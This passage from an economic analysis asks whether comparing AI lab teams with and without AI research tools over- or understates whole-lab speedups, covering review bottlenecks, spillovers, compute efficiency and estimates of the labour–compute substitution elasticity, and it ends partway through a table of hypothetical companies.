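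The analogy with a lab is loose. The control patients never use the queue, whereas a lab's teams without tools send their work to the same reviewers as everyone else. Congestion therefore reduces the measured effect in the medical trial, but in the first-come lab it slows both groups and leaves the contrast at 2.0, so the lab's comparison doesn't reveal that reviewers are overloaded. Patients can also recover without help, while unreviewed code stays unapproved unless the lab changes its rules. And the number of patients limits how long their queue can get, since no patient can lapse twice at once, but agents can keep submitting work however long the queue is. Boutilier and colleagues mention research on a closer case, a platform with fixed capacity where the treatment changes how likely users are to join the queue. In a lab, as in the medical trial, an effect measured with one ratio of staff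 to users may not hold at another.

### Evidence from software teams

The most detailed evidence on what happens to review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the main codebase.

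The company roughly reached its target. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month in April 2026, 2.09 times the 21.2 a month in early 2025. Because the number of active developers also grew, the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the average reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

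In the queue example, that would have produced an endless backlog, but the company changed how it reviewed:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew about 3.1-fold while the share with comments fell from 39% to 21%, so the number with comments grew about 1.7-fold. That is close to the 1.5-fold growth in reviewers, and the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month. If the company had required comments on the same 39% of pull requests, and reviewers had not found time for more, volume could have grown only about 1.7-fold. Reviewers might have commented more if the rules had required it, so this rough estimate of the limit is probably somewhat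 low.

Pull requests that got careful human review became slower to merge. Before volume rose sharply, the slowest tenth of pull requests that a human reviewed with comments took more than about 63 hours from the first piece of code to the merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Overall merge times improved again in 2026, mainly because more pull requests skipped this kind of review.

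It is harder to tell whether quality suffered. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undo earlier changes declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't rule out faults that nobody has found yet or code that is becoming harder to maintain. The merge rate is also a weaker measure of quality once reviewers have become more lenient.

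The study also has a figure that resembles a team contrast. It compares each developer's submissions before and after adopting AI with those of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. The preferred estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use reached in April 2026. It counts submitted pull requests, the work entering the review queue, because merging also depends on reviewers. A related estimate hardly changes when the researchers count only merged pull requests. Review could still have been congested, because colleagues with and without AI would have faced the same delays and the comparison would not detect them.

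Here the company-wide rise of 2.09 is larger than the gain found by comparing colleagues, the opposite of what we would expect if reviewers were running out of time. But the company-wide figure also includes everything else that changed over the year, and developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it. The company had many new projects and no limit on AI spending, so the authors treat their results as an upper bound for the industry. The company's experience shows that a company can escape a review bottleneck by changing its rules, but not that an AI lab could do so without giving up more.

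#### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied later stages of software production, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer who had not. They measured the second developer's work exactly one year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI without leaving a public trace.

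The most autonomous agents, together with earlier tools, raised commits, or saved sets of code changes, by as much as 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software rose by 30%. The release figure leaves out the most autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, which is a fairer comparison but still much more than the rise in releases.

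The authors explain the gap with a model in which software passes through six stages, from lines of code to releases. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with effort at that stage, such as checking and coordination. If one stage's input rises by a factor A and nothing else changes, its output rises by a factor of

[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

This is the same kind of production function as before, except that σ now describes how easily more code can replace human effort at the next stage, and θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its input rises by one percent. The best-fitting values are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. With these values, unlimited code could raise the next stage's output by at most 59%, and after four further stages it would raise releases by only about 9%.

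Those values come only from early autocomplete tools, which suggest code as a developer types. Later agents raised output at the middle stages by considerably more than the model predicted from their effect on lines of code, probably because they also help organise changes and prepare pull requests. The limit for current tools should therefore be higher than 9%, and the measured gains already exceed that figure.

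The study does not measure how long review takes. Releases may have lagged because of review, but also because of testing or the need to decide what was worth building. Developers may also have put more into each release, in which case counting releases understates the gain. The release estimate also covers far fewer people, because it includes only developers who had released something shortly before adopting the tool. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that was 2,800 of the 17,346 adopters in the comparison of commits.

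The study also does not compare a partial rollout with a full one. Its comparison developers worked a year earlier, so they did not compete with the adopters for reviewers, whereas a lab's teams without the tools would. The study is better evidence that coding speedups shrink before they reach the finished product than that comparing teams with and without the tools overstates the gain by any particular amount.

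### Getting more review done

The ceiling of 1.43 in the queue example depends on the lab continuing to review as it did before. A lab with a growing backlog would probably respond by using AI reviewers, relaxing its standards or assigning more people to review.

AI review could remove the ceiling. If AI reviewers took half of the 14 daily items, human reviewers would again receive seven, and finished work could double. The harm would depend on how many mistakes AI reviewers miss. Suppose, for illustration, that one item in 20 contains a serious mistake, and that human reviewers catch 80% of these and AI reviewers 60%. Before the rollout, one serious mistake gets through about every 14 working days. With AI reviewing half the items, one gets through about every five days, so missed mistakes triple while finished work doubles. A mistake in a small experiment may waste a day, but one in the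 main training run could waste weeks of compute. AI reviewers also run on chips from the compute pool.

It is still unclear whether AI reviewers are worse than people at finding mistakes in research code, and He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate them. At their company, AI review did not remove the need for people, and AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge, after controlling for author, month and size. AI reviewers may be better suited to routine code changes than to decisions about which large run should get the chips.

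Reviewers can save time without any new technology by relaxing their standards. To handle 14 items a day with the original wait of a third of a day, they would need a capacity of 17 a day, so they would have to spend 41% less time on each item. If the items also get longer, reviewers must relax their standards further. The median pull request at the company grew from 35 to 61 lines.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Such pull requests were merged faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little stake in a project than when they came from its core members.

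Companies that develop AI have been more cautious, at least in code they publish. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 179 AI developers and 45 larger organisations with AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Reviewers did write fewer comments per thousand lines, whether or not AI had helped with the code. These figures may not reflect how these companies review their private training code, where mistakes can be far more serious.

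Less thorough review may also slow down later work. If only an agent has read a piece of code, the next person who has to change it may need longer to understand it. That delay would not show up in the merge rate or the number of undone changes for some time.

Adding reviewers preserves the standard but takes people away from research. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice to make development teams smaller and move resources to the bottlenecks at the end of the process. Suppose the example lab raises the share of staff time spent on review from 10% to 16%, with the rest going to research. The reviewers can then handle 16 items a day, while the researchers submit 13.1 instead of 14. The whole-lab effect is 1.87, well above the ceiling of 1.43 and not far below the contrast of 2.0. On these numbers, a review bottleneck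 looks much easier to relieve than a shortage of chips.

The main drawback of adding reviewers is delay, because a new reviewer has to know the codebase and have good judgement about experiments. If training takes 60 working days, the backlog reaches 240 items before the new reviewers start. The enlarged group can then handle about three more items a day than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes another 82 working days. A measurement during the first 60 days would put the whole-lab effect at 1.43, although it would later rise to 1.87.

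## The case that the figure is too low: teams help each other and capacity grows

The figure from a partial rollout could be too low because a lab can add capacity and its teams share code and findings. In the last example, adding reviewers raised the whole-lab effect from 1.43 to 1.87. A lab short of chips can also buy more or get more work out of the ones it has. As before, the worked examples are original calculations.

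### Shared code and findings

Unlike a chip, a result can be used by any number of teams at once, so an agent that helps one team can also speed up the others. Suppose an agent helps one team write a program that loads training data twice as fast. Once the team adds it to the shared codebase, every team's experiments finish sooner, including those of teams without agents. Similarly, if one team shows that a way of filtering data does not work, the other nine need not try it.

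Take the lab of ten equal teams and set the shortage of compute aside for the moment. The tools raise a team's own output 1.4 times, and shared code and findings raise every team's output by 20% times the treated share:

| Treated share (p) | Each team with tools | Each team without tools | Team contrast | Lab output per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.02 | 1.4 | 1.06 |
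| 0.5 | 1.54 | 1.10 | 1.4 | 1.32 |
| 0.9 | 1.65 | 1.18 | 1.4 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 1.68 | – | – | 1.68 |

The contrast is 1.4 throughout, but the whole-lab effect is 1.4 × 1.2 = 1.68. At half rollout, the teams without tools produce 10% more than they did at the start, so their output no longer shows what a lab without AI would produce.

The size of the error depends on who can use the shared material. If only teams with agents can, perhaps because nobody else has time to read hundreds of experiment logs, the contrast at half rollout is 1.54, not far below 1.68. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives a reason to expect something like this. He points out that AI researchers could share code and logs without years of training, although he is writing about fully automated research.

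Trammell also gives a reason to doubt that the figure is too low. Two teams that discover the same thing have produced little more than one team would have. He argues that copies of today's AI models generate much more similar ideas than an equal number of people do, so ten teams using the same agent may try many of the same ideas. In the example, if an extra sixth of the lab's results at full rollout repeated other teams' results, the whole-lab effect would fall from 1.68 to 1.40, and the contrast would be right.

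Some historical evidence suggests that producers learn from their neighbours when a technology is new. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) studied French cotton-spinning mills in the early nineteenth century, soon after spinning moved from workers' homes into factories. Mills close to highly productive mills were themselves more productive. The pattern did not appear in metallurgy or paper milling, where owners had long known how to run a plant, and it disappeared from cotton spinning once the knowledge had spread. Those comparisons make it less likely that good locations explain the result. But the mills were separate businesses working out how to lay out a factory, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about research teams that can read each other's code.

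An experiment with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for email, meetings and documents, is closer to the case of a lab. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers at 66 firms and chose at random who got the assistant. They found no significant difference in its effects between workers who had more close colleagues with access and those who had fewer. But even in the group with more such colleagues, only 37% of close colleagues had access on average, and the researchers say they may have been unable to detect team-level effects.

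That kind of test could miss spillovers even if it included more people. In the table above, the spillover is nine times as large at a treated share of 0.9 as at 0.1, but the ratio between teams with and without tools is the same.

For the contrast to be too low, spillovers also have to outweigh the competition for chips. In the square-root lab, where compute moves freely and the tools double effective labour, the contrast is 2.0. A 20% spillover raises the whole-lab effect only from 1.41 to 1.70, so the contrast is still too high. The contrast is too low only if the spillover at full rollout exceeds 41%. If each team has a fixed quota of chips, the contrast is 1.41 and any positive spillover makes it too low.

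Shared code can help other teams within days, so its effect would often arrive during a trial of a few months. Output could still fall among the teams without tools if they are losing chips at the same time. In the square-root lab at half rollout, a spillover of 10% lifts their output from 0.82 to 0.90, still below its starting level. A manager who saw that drop could easily conclude, wrongly, that the equipped teams' work hadn't helped them.

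### Work done in sequence

Research projects often pass from one team to another. Suppose one team prepares the data, a second writes the training code and a third tests the result, and each stage takes ten days. The tools halve the time a stage takes. A project may also need a 20-day training run, which the tools do not shorten:

| | No team has tools | One team has tools | All three have tools |
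|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages | 30 days | 25 days (1.2 times faster) | 15 days (2.0 times faster) |
| Three stages and a 20-day training run | 50 days | 45 days (1.11 times faster) | 35 days (1.43 times faster) |

A lab that equipped one of its three teams and timed whole projects would find a speedup of 1.2 if 30-day projects then took 25 days. Equipping all three teams would cut the time to 15 days, making projects 100% faster, not the 60% found by multiplying the first team's 20% gain by three. Each team saves the same five days, but five days is a larger fraction of a project that is already shorter.

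This error arises when the lab times whole projects rather than comparing teams. If the lab timed the teams, it would find that the equipped team works twice as fast as the others. That figure would be right for the three stages alone, but too high for a project that includes a training run.

The contrast can be too low if the three teams work like stations on an assembly line, each on a different project. If each stage takes ten days, the lab finishes a project every ten days. Suppose only the second team gets tools, which let it finish its stage in five days. The first team still sends it a project only every ten days, so it spends half its time waiting. All three teams still complete one stage every ten days, so the contrast in completed work is 1.0. If all three had the tools, the lab would finish a project every five days, a whole-lab effect of 2.0.

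Which team gets the tools therefore matters. If the first team had got them instead, it could have completed twice as many stages as the others, giving a contrast of 2.0. But half of its work would have sat waiting for the second team, and the lab would have finished no more projects than before.

The GitHub evidence in the previous section partly fits this picture, since agents, which help at more stages than autocomplete tools, also had more effect at later stages. But those agents were better in other ways too, so their wider coverage may explain only part of the difference.

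The training run limits the possible speedup. Even if the tools reduced all three stages to nothing, the project would still take 20 days, down from 50, so it could be at most 2.5 times faster. The limit is stricter on the assembly line. If the lab has chips for only one such run at a time, it finishes one project every 20 days with or without the tools. Trammell explains that extra researchers cannot remove this kind of delay because parts of a training run have to wait for earlier parts to finish. More chips allow more runs side by side, but shortening a single run takes something like faster chips.

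The gain from equipping every stage should appear quickly, once a project has passed through all of them, which takes 35 days in the example with a training run. It will not appear in a trial that equips scattered teams, however long the trial lasts, because no project in the trial passes only through teams with tools.

### More work from the same chips

The case that the partial figure is too high assumed a fixed compute pool. AI tools may get more work out of that pool by making the software that runs on the chips more efficient. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes several such gains in the software that serves the company's models to users.

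The 20% cut in serving costs mentioned earlier came mainly from improving kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on the chips. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote and optimised these on its own. The model also worked on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. It designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model, monitored the training and intervened when hardware failed. This raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15%. OpenAI says the model also helped spread requests more evenly across chips and that this "dramatically" reduced costs, but it gives no figure.

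OpenAI made all these measurements itself. It does not describe the baseline in detail or estimate how much its engineers would have achieved without the model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tools. The gains are also in serving users, not running experiments. Some probably carry over to research, since the lab's own agents need serving too. Chips that customers no longer need could also move to research, but OpenAI's stated aim is to serve more tokens with the same hardware, so much of the saving may go to customers.

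How much would the pool have to stretch before the contrast became too low? Suppose again that the tools double effective labour and compute moves freely between teams, so that the contrast is 2.0. The whole-lab effect then depends on how much the lab's effective compute grows and on the elasticity of substitution, σ:

| Effective compute relative to the start | Whole-lab effect if σ = 1 | Whole-lab effect if σ = 0.5 | Whole-lab effect with fixed proportions |
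|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1.25 | 1.58 | 1.54 | 1.25 |
| 1.50 | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3.00 | 2.45 | 2.40 | 2.00 |

All three columns reach 2.0 in the same row because returns to scale are constant. The contrast is therefore right only if effective compute grows by the same factor as effective labour, and too low only if effective compute grows by more. With fixed proportions, the contrast is never too low, because extra chips add nothing once labour is the scarce input.

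A 20% cut in costs lets the same chips do 1.25 times as much work. If OpenAI's saving applied to all of a lab's research compute, the whole-lab effect at σ = 1 would rise from 1.41 to 1.58. With a further 15% gain, the chips would do about 1.44 times as much work and the effect would be 1.70. Even on these generous assumptions, the contrast of 2.0 overstates the whole-lab effect.

Further savings of the same kind may be harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel running at 50% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two. In this example, a twofold gain across all research compute would be just enough to make the contrast right. Research methods may have more room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues note that some other algorithms have become more efficient by orders of magnitude.

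Efficiency gains and shared findings can also combine. With a 20% spillover in the square-root lab, effective compute has to grow by 39% rather than 100% for the whole-lab effect to reach 2.0. This makes it more plausible that the partial figure is too low, although both effects would have to be fairly large.

When a team with AI tools improves a kernel, every team's jobs run faster as soon as the lab installs it. This may well happen during a trial, but it raises both groups' output, so the comparison between them doesn't change.

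### A larger budget

Faster research can also bring in money for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models raise a company's revenue, the revenue pays for more compute, and the compute helps produce better models. They think this is clearly already happening at individual companies. But they leave such loops out of their main calculation, partly because they expect the loops to be slower than AI's direct effect on research.

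The link between the tools and the extra chips is also weak. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, according to an estimate the authors cite, but investors fund most of the labs' spending. They may invest because they expect AI to speed up research, before anyone has measured a speedup, or for reasons unrelated to a lab's internal tools.

Attributing all growth in compute to the tools can lead to a large error. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months. Suppose the square-root lab's pool doubles over seven months while all its teams get tools that double their effective labour. Output per team rises from 1.0 to 2.0. The larger pool would have raised it to 1.41 without any tools, and the tools multiplied that by another 1.41, the same whole-lab effect as in the fixed pool. A manager who credits the tools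 with the whole rise will wrongly conclude that the contrast of 2.0 was right.

The tools' effect should include only the chips the lab would not have bought without them. Suppose the lab would have had 20 units of compute without the tools, but investors fund 25 because it is progressing faster. Output per team is then √(2 × 2.5) = 2.24, compared with 1.41 without the tools, so the whole-lab effect is 1.58. This is the product of a factor of 1.41 from better tools at a given budget and a factor of 1.12 from the larger budget they made possible.

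Someone forecasting the lab's pace should count both factors. A manager deciding whether to buy tools or chips should count only the first as a gain in productivity, because the five extra units cost money that could have bought chips for a lab without tools. A measured whole-lab effect is hard to interpret unless the lab says which factors the measurement includes.

The difference between partial and general equilibrium also applies between companies. One lab with more money can outbid others for chips without much effect on their price. If every lab speeds up and tries to buy more, the price rises until manufacturers can expand production. A forecast for the whole industry should therefore assume less extra compute than a single successful lab's experience would suggest. In either case, the chips are likely to arrive after a trial of a few months has ended.

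### Reorganising the work

Giving people better tools may achieve little until an organisation changes how they work together. Factory electrification is an example. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how American factories at first often added electric motors to their existing equipment, with each motor turning a shaft that drove a group of machines. Later, factories gave each machine its own motor, which let them lay out machines on a single floor in the order in which materials moved through the plant.

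For about three decades, manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Electricity supplied just over half of factory power at the start of that decade and nearly 80% at the end, so a study done when factories were half electrified would have missed much of the benefit.

David and Wright attribute only part of the surge to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, and industrial wages rose by 50 to 70% relative to prices, which encouraged employers to hire more selectively and keep workers longer. They explain the long delay partly by cost, since electricity was expensive at first and it made little sense to tear down a steam-powered factory that still worked.

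More recent work suggests that reorganisation need not take so long. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared industries that used a lot of power with those that used little, in counties near to and far from early hydroelectric plants. Where hydropower was close, energy-intensive industries were already gaining by 1900. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, they had also invested in more machinery and changed the mix of skills they employed. When the researchers compared industries without regard to location, they found the long delay that earlier historians had described. This suggests that many factories were slow to benefit because they lacked cheap power, not because reorganising was so difficult.

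For an AI lab, this weakens the case for a very long delay. Its teams can start using agents without waiting for a new building or a power line. But "fast" in this study means within a decade, since the data come mostly from censuses ten years apart. The study is therefore weak evidence of what a lab could reorganise within a three-month trial.

The electrification studies also measure a contrast between firms, which can differ from the total effect. Damron (2025) found in *Gains from Factory Electrification* that North Carolina manufacturers that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. Some of the relative gain in output could have come from customers they took from competitors, so it does not show how much manufacturing as a whole gained.

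In the Copilot experiment, workers changed the parts of their work that they could change alone. Those who used the assistant spent two fewer hours a week on email in the second half of the six-month experiment, but Dillon and colleagues detected no shift in the amount or mix of tasks they did. An earlier version of the study found no significant change in time spent in meetings, which people cannot easily shorten without their colleagues' agreement. The tool may have been too weak to change more. But a lab that has equipped only half its teams also has difficulty changing shared work, because its meetings, handovers and review rules still have to suit the other half.

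An experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble suggests how a lab might reorganize after a full rollout. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that 791 professionals spent a day developing product ideas, alone or in pairs and with or without AI. People working alone with AI produced solutions about as good as those of pairs without it. If that held for research, a lab could split its pairs and staff twice as many projects. A trial that kept every team intact would not test this. The lab would still need chips for the additional projects. It would also need people to choose between them, since AI improved the ideas more than the selection of the best ones.

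## How much a lab can gain without more compute

New chips take time to arrive, so a lab that gives AI tools to every team must at first work with roughly the compute it already has. Its gain then depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra research labour can replace experimental compute. When chips move freely between teams, a partial rollout can't be used to estimate σ, because σ cancels out of the comparison between teams with and without the tools. Researchers have tried to infer σ from prices, other industries, thought experiments and interviews, with very different results.

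### Doubling labour and multiplying it by a hundred

The disagreement matters far more for very powerful tools than for modest ones. The table below applies the constant-elasticity formula to a lab with fixed compute and equal weights on labour and experimental compute. Like the earlier examples, it is an original calculation. It gives both σ and the formula's exponent, ρ, because some authors quote ρ instead.

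| σ | ρ | Speedup if labour doubles | Speedup if labour grows 100-fold | Speedup with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 1.47 | 35 | no limit |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 1.38 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | −∞ | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1 |

Doubling labour would speed up the lab by 41% if σ is 1 and by 33% if σ is 0.5. Few decisions would depend on that difference. But a hundredfold increase in labour would make the lab ten times as fast if σ is 1 and only twice as fast if σ is 0.5.

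With equal weights, the first 1% of extra labour raises output by about 0.5%, whatever the elasticity σ is. A lower σ makes that return shrink faster as labour grows relative to compute, but doubling labour doesn't shrink it much unless σ is very low. Even at σ = 0.2, doubling labour raises output by 17%.

Today's tools probably multiply labour by a factor much closer to 2 than to 100, since the survey of OpenAI's researchers implied a multiplier of about 1.67. The median researcher was also willing to give up 30% of compute to keep using agents, which is some evidence against fixed proportions. If output depended strictly on compute, that trade would reduce output by 30% and gain nothing. However, people may overrate tools they enjoy using.

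### Evidence from wages and chip prices

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* contains what its authors describe as the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They looked at how the companies changed their mix of inputs as prices changed. If a company minimises its costs, then

ln(compute / staff) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of compute)

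Suppose the price of chips halves relative to researchers' wages. A company with σ = 0 keeps the same compute per researcher, because extra chips would sit idle. A company with σ = 1 doubles its compute per researcher, and one with σ = 2.58 increases it sixfold.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. That gives 25 observations, one per company per year, but the regressions use 27. Headcounts come from a commercial database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from financial statements where these exist and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. For chip prices, Whitfill and Wu used the rental rates of the cloud provider each company was probably using.

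They estimated σ in two ways. One version counts all research compute. The other counts how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest training runs, because researchers may need bigger experiments as their models grow. The answers are 2.58 and −0.10, and they remain far apart in most of the checks:

| Sample or method | σ, counting all research compute | σ, counting frontier-size experiments |
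|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Chip prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

An elasticity can't be below zero in the model, but the main negative estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So doubling labour would speed up a lab by 47% in one version and not at all in the other, which is a large difference even for today's tools.

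Both versions start from the fact that companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. One version uses the price of a given amount of computation, which fell sharply relative to wages over the decade. To spend a larger share on compute as it got cheaper, companies must have bought far more of it per employee, as they would if compute replaced labour easily. The other version uses the price of a single frontier-size experiment, which rose relative to wages because the largest training runs grew so fast. If companies spent a larger share on experiments even as these became more expensive, they presumably couldn't do without them.

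The version that counts all compute has somewhat better data. But adding the size of the largest training runs to the regression drastically changes the estimate of σ, which shouldn't happen if this version is correct. The estimate is also sensitive to how chip prices are calculated. A different method lowers it from above 1 to 0.89, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

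This version also overestimates σ if better algorithms let a lab run the same experiment on fewer chips, because the effective price of compute has then fallen faster than the rental price. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rose by 1% whenever wages rose by 1% relative to chip prices. The regression would then estimate σ + (σ − 1) instead of σ, so an estimate of 2.58 would mean a true value of 1.79. If efficiency rose by 2% instead, the true value would be 1.53. The correction brings σ closer to 1 but not below it. It does not affect the version that counts frontier-size experiments, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest runs by the same proportion.

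The frontier-size version has a more basic weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The number of frontier-size experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. A Monte Carlo simulation gives the estimate a standard error of 0.42, so it is compatible with values of σ up to about 0.7. At σ = 0.7, doubling labour would speed up a lab by 38%.

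Whitfill and Wu later co-wrote a paper with Cunningham and colleagues that describes these findings as inconclusive, both because of data quality and because nobody knows whether labs need more experimental compute as their training runs grow.

### How labs divide their research compute

The one-third assumption comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. It seems inconsistent with the estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments. Both figures could be right if much of what OpenAI recorded as training went into runs that never became products. A constant error in the assumption would not distort the estimates of σ, but an error that changed over the years would.

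Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, based the 90% figure on media reports. Newer evidence became available when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public. Denain and Wu (2026) used it in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* to compare the two companies with OpenAI. At all three, the final training runs of released models took a small share of R&D compute spending. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for the OLMo 3 family of models.

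On these figures, a lab can gain little experimental compute by shrinking its final runs. If those runs take 10% of the pool, cancelling all of them would give the experiments only 11% more. Reducing idle time may help more. Epoch AI points out that experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while people debug code or prepare the next run. Experiments therefore account for a smaller share of the computation done than of spending. Tools that reduced this idle time would increase the lab's effective compute.

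The split also gives a rough estimate of how many large experiments a lab can run. If one final run takes a tenth of the compute pool, the rest is enough for nine experiments of the same size, or 900 at a hundredth of the size. Faster researchers can choose them more carefully, but they can't run more than 900 without making each one smaller or more efficient.

### The argument for a ceiling

Economists' estimates for other industries generally put σ below 1, which implies a limit on what labour can achieve alone. When ρ is negative, the labour term in the formula shrinks towards zero as labour grows without limit, and the speedup approaches

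(1 − a)^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight on labour. With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, this is 0.5^(−5), or 32. On that view, even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could speed up AI progress only about thirtyfold without more compute.

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, lays out this argument and then criticises it. He was responding to an Epoch AI post that used an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of about 6. The estimates he had heard of imply ceilings from about 2 to 100.

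One of his objections is that economists typically estimate σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two. Using those estimates to predict the effect of a million AI researchers means extrapolating far beyond the data. This objection is much weaker for current tools, because a doubling of labour is within the range the estimates cover. It is still doubtful whether a factory is a good guide to an AI lab.

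Davidson also points out that the estimates describe what happens when a business has more workers, not when its workers think faster or better. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. Today's agents speed up parts of a researcher's work, so they may be worth more than an equal amount of extra labour from ordinary colleagues. Part of that extra value would appear in the formula as a higher labour multiplier.

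Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, possibly because businesses eventually find ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise a lab in days or weeks. A lab that people still run would probably take longer, so the lower, short-run estimates may be a better guide to its first months after a full rollout.

Davidson's other objections are that a lab can run more experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips as algorithms improve, and that it can look for improvements that require few large experiments, such as better software around an existing model. He finds a ceiling below ten implausible after discussing with AI researchers what they could do with abundant labour. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to σ between 0.83 and 1.

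He thinks the difference between those two values is small until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. With equal weights, the formula gives speedups of 1.41 and 1.40 when labour doubles, but already 32 and 10 when it grows a thousandfold.

#### A historical objection and its limits

In the comments on Davidson's post, one reader argued from the history of AI research that σ cannot be low. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while labour has grown by only three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, the shortage of labour would have made extra chips almost useless.

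Suppose labour and compute were balanced at the start, with equal weights in the formula, and the ratio of compute to labour then rose 100,000-fold. Another 1% of compute would raise output by only 0.01% if ρ is −0.4, and by 0.09% if ρ is −0.2. Labs would hardly spend so much on chips for such a small return. Davidson found this argument persuasive and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2.

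But he noted that the argument is weaker if labs need experiments close in size to their largest runs. The number of such experiments has not grown by orders of magnitude, because the largest runs have grown along with the supply of chips. Davidson suspects that it has even fallen. He thinks this counts against the idea that such experiments are essential, because algorithms kept improving anyway. Another reader replied that each lab may still have run as many as before by spending more on them, even if the industry as a whole ran fewer.

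Much of the dispute about σ is therefore about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Extra researchers can keep finding useful work if a lab can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth the size of its largest, but they will soon be waiting for chips if important results appear only at full scale.

### A company with too few researchers

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) approaches the question by imagining three companies with the same total compute:

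| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | median at a leading AI company | like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | like the world's best 100 |
| Total compute, in years of use of one H100 chip | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

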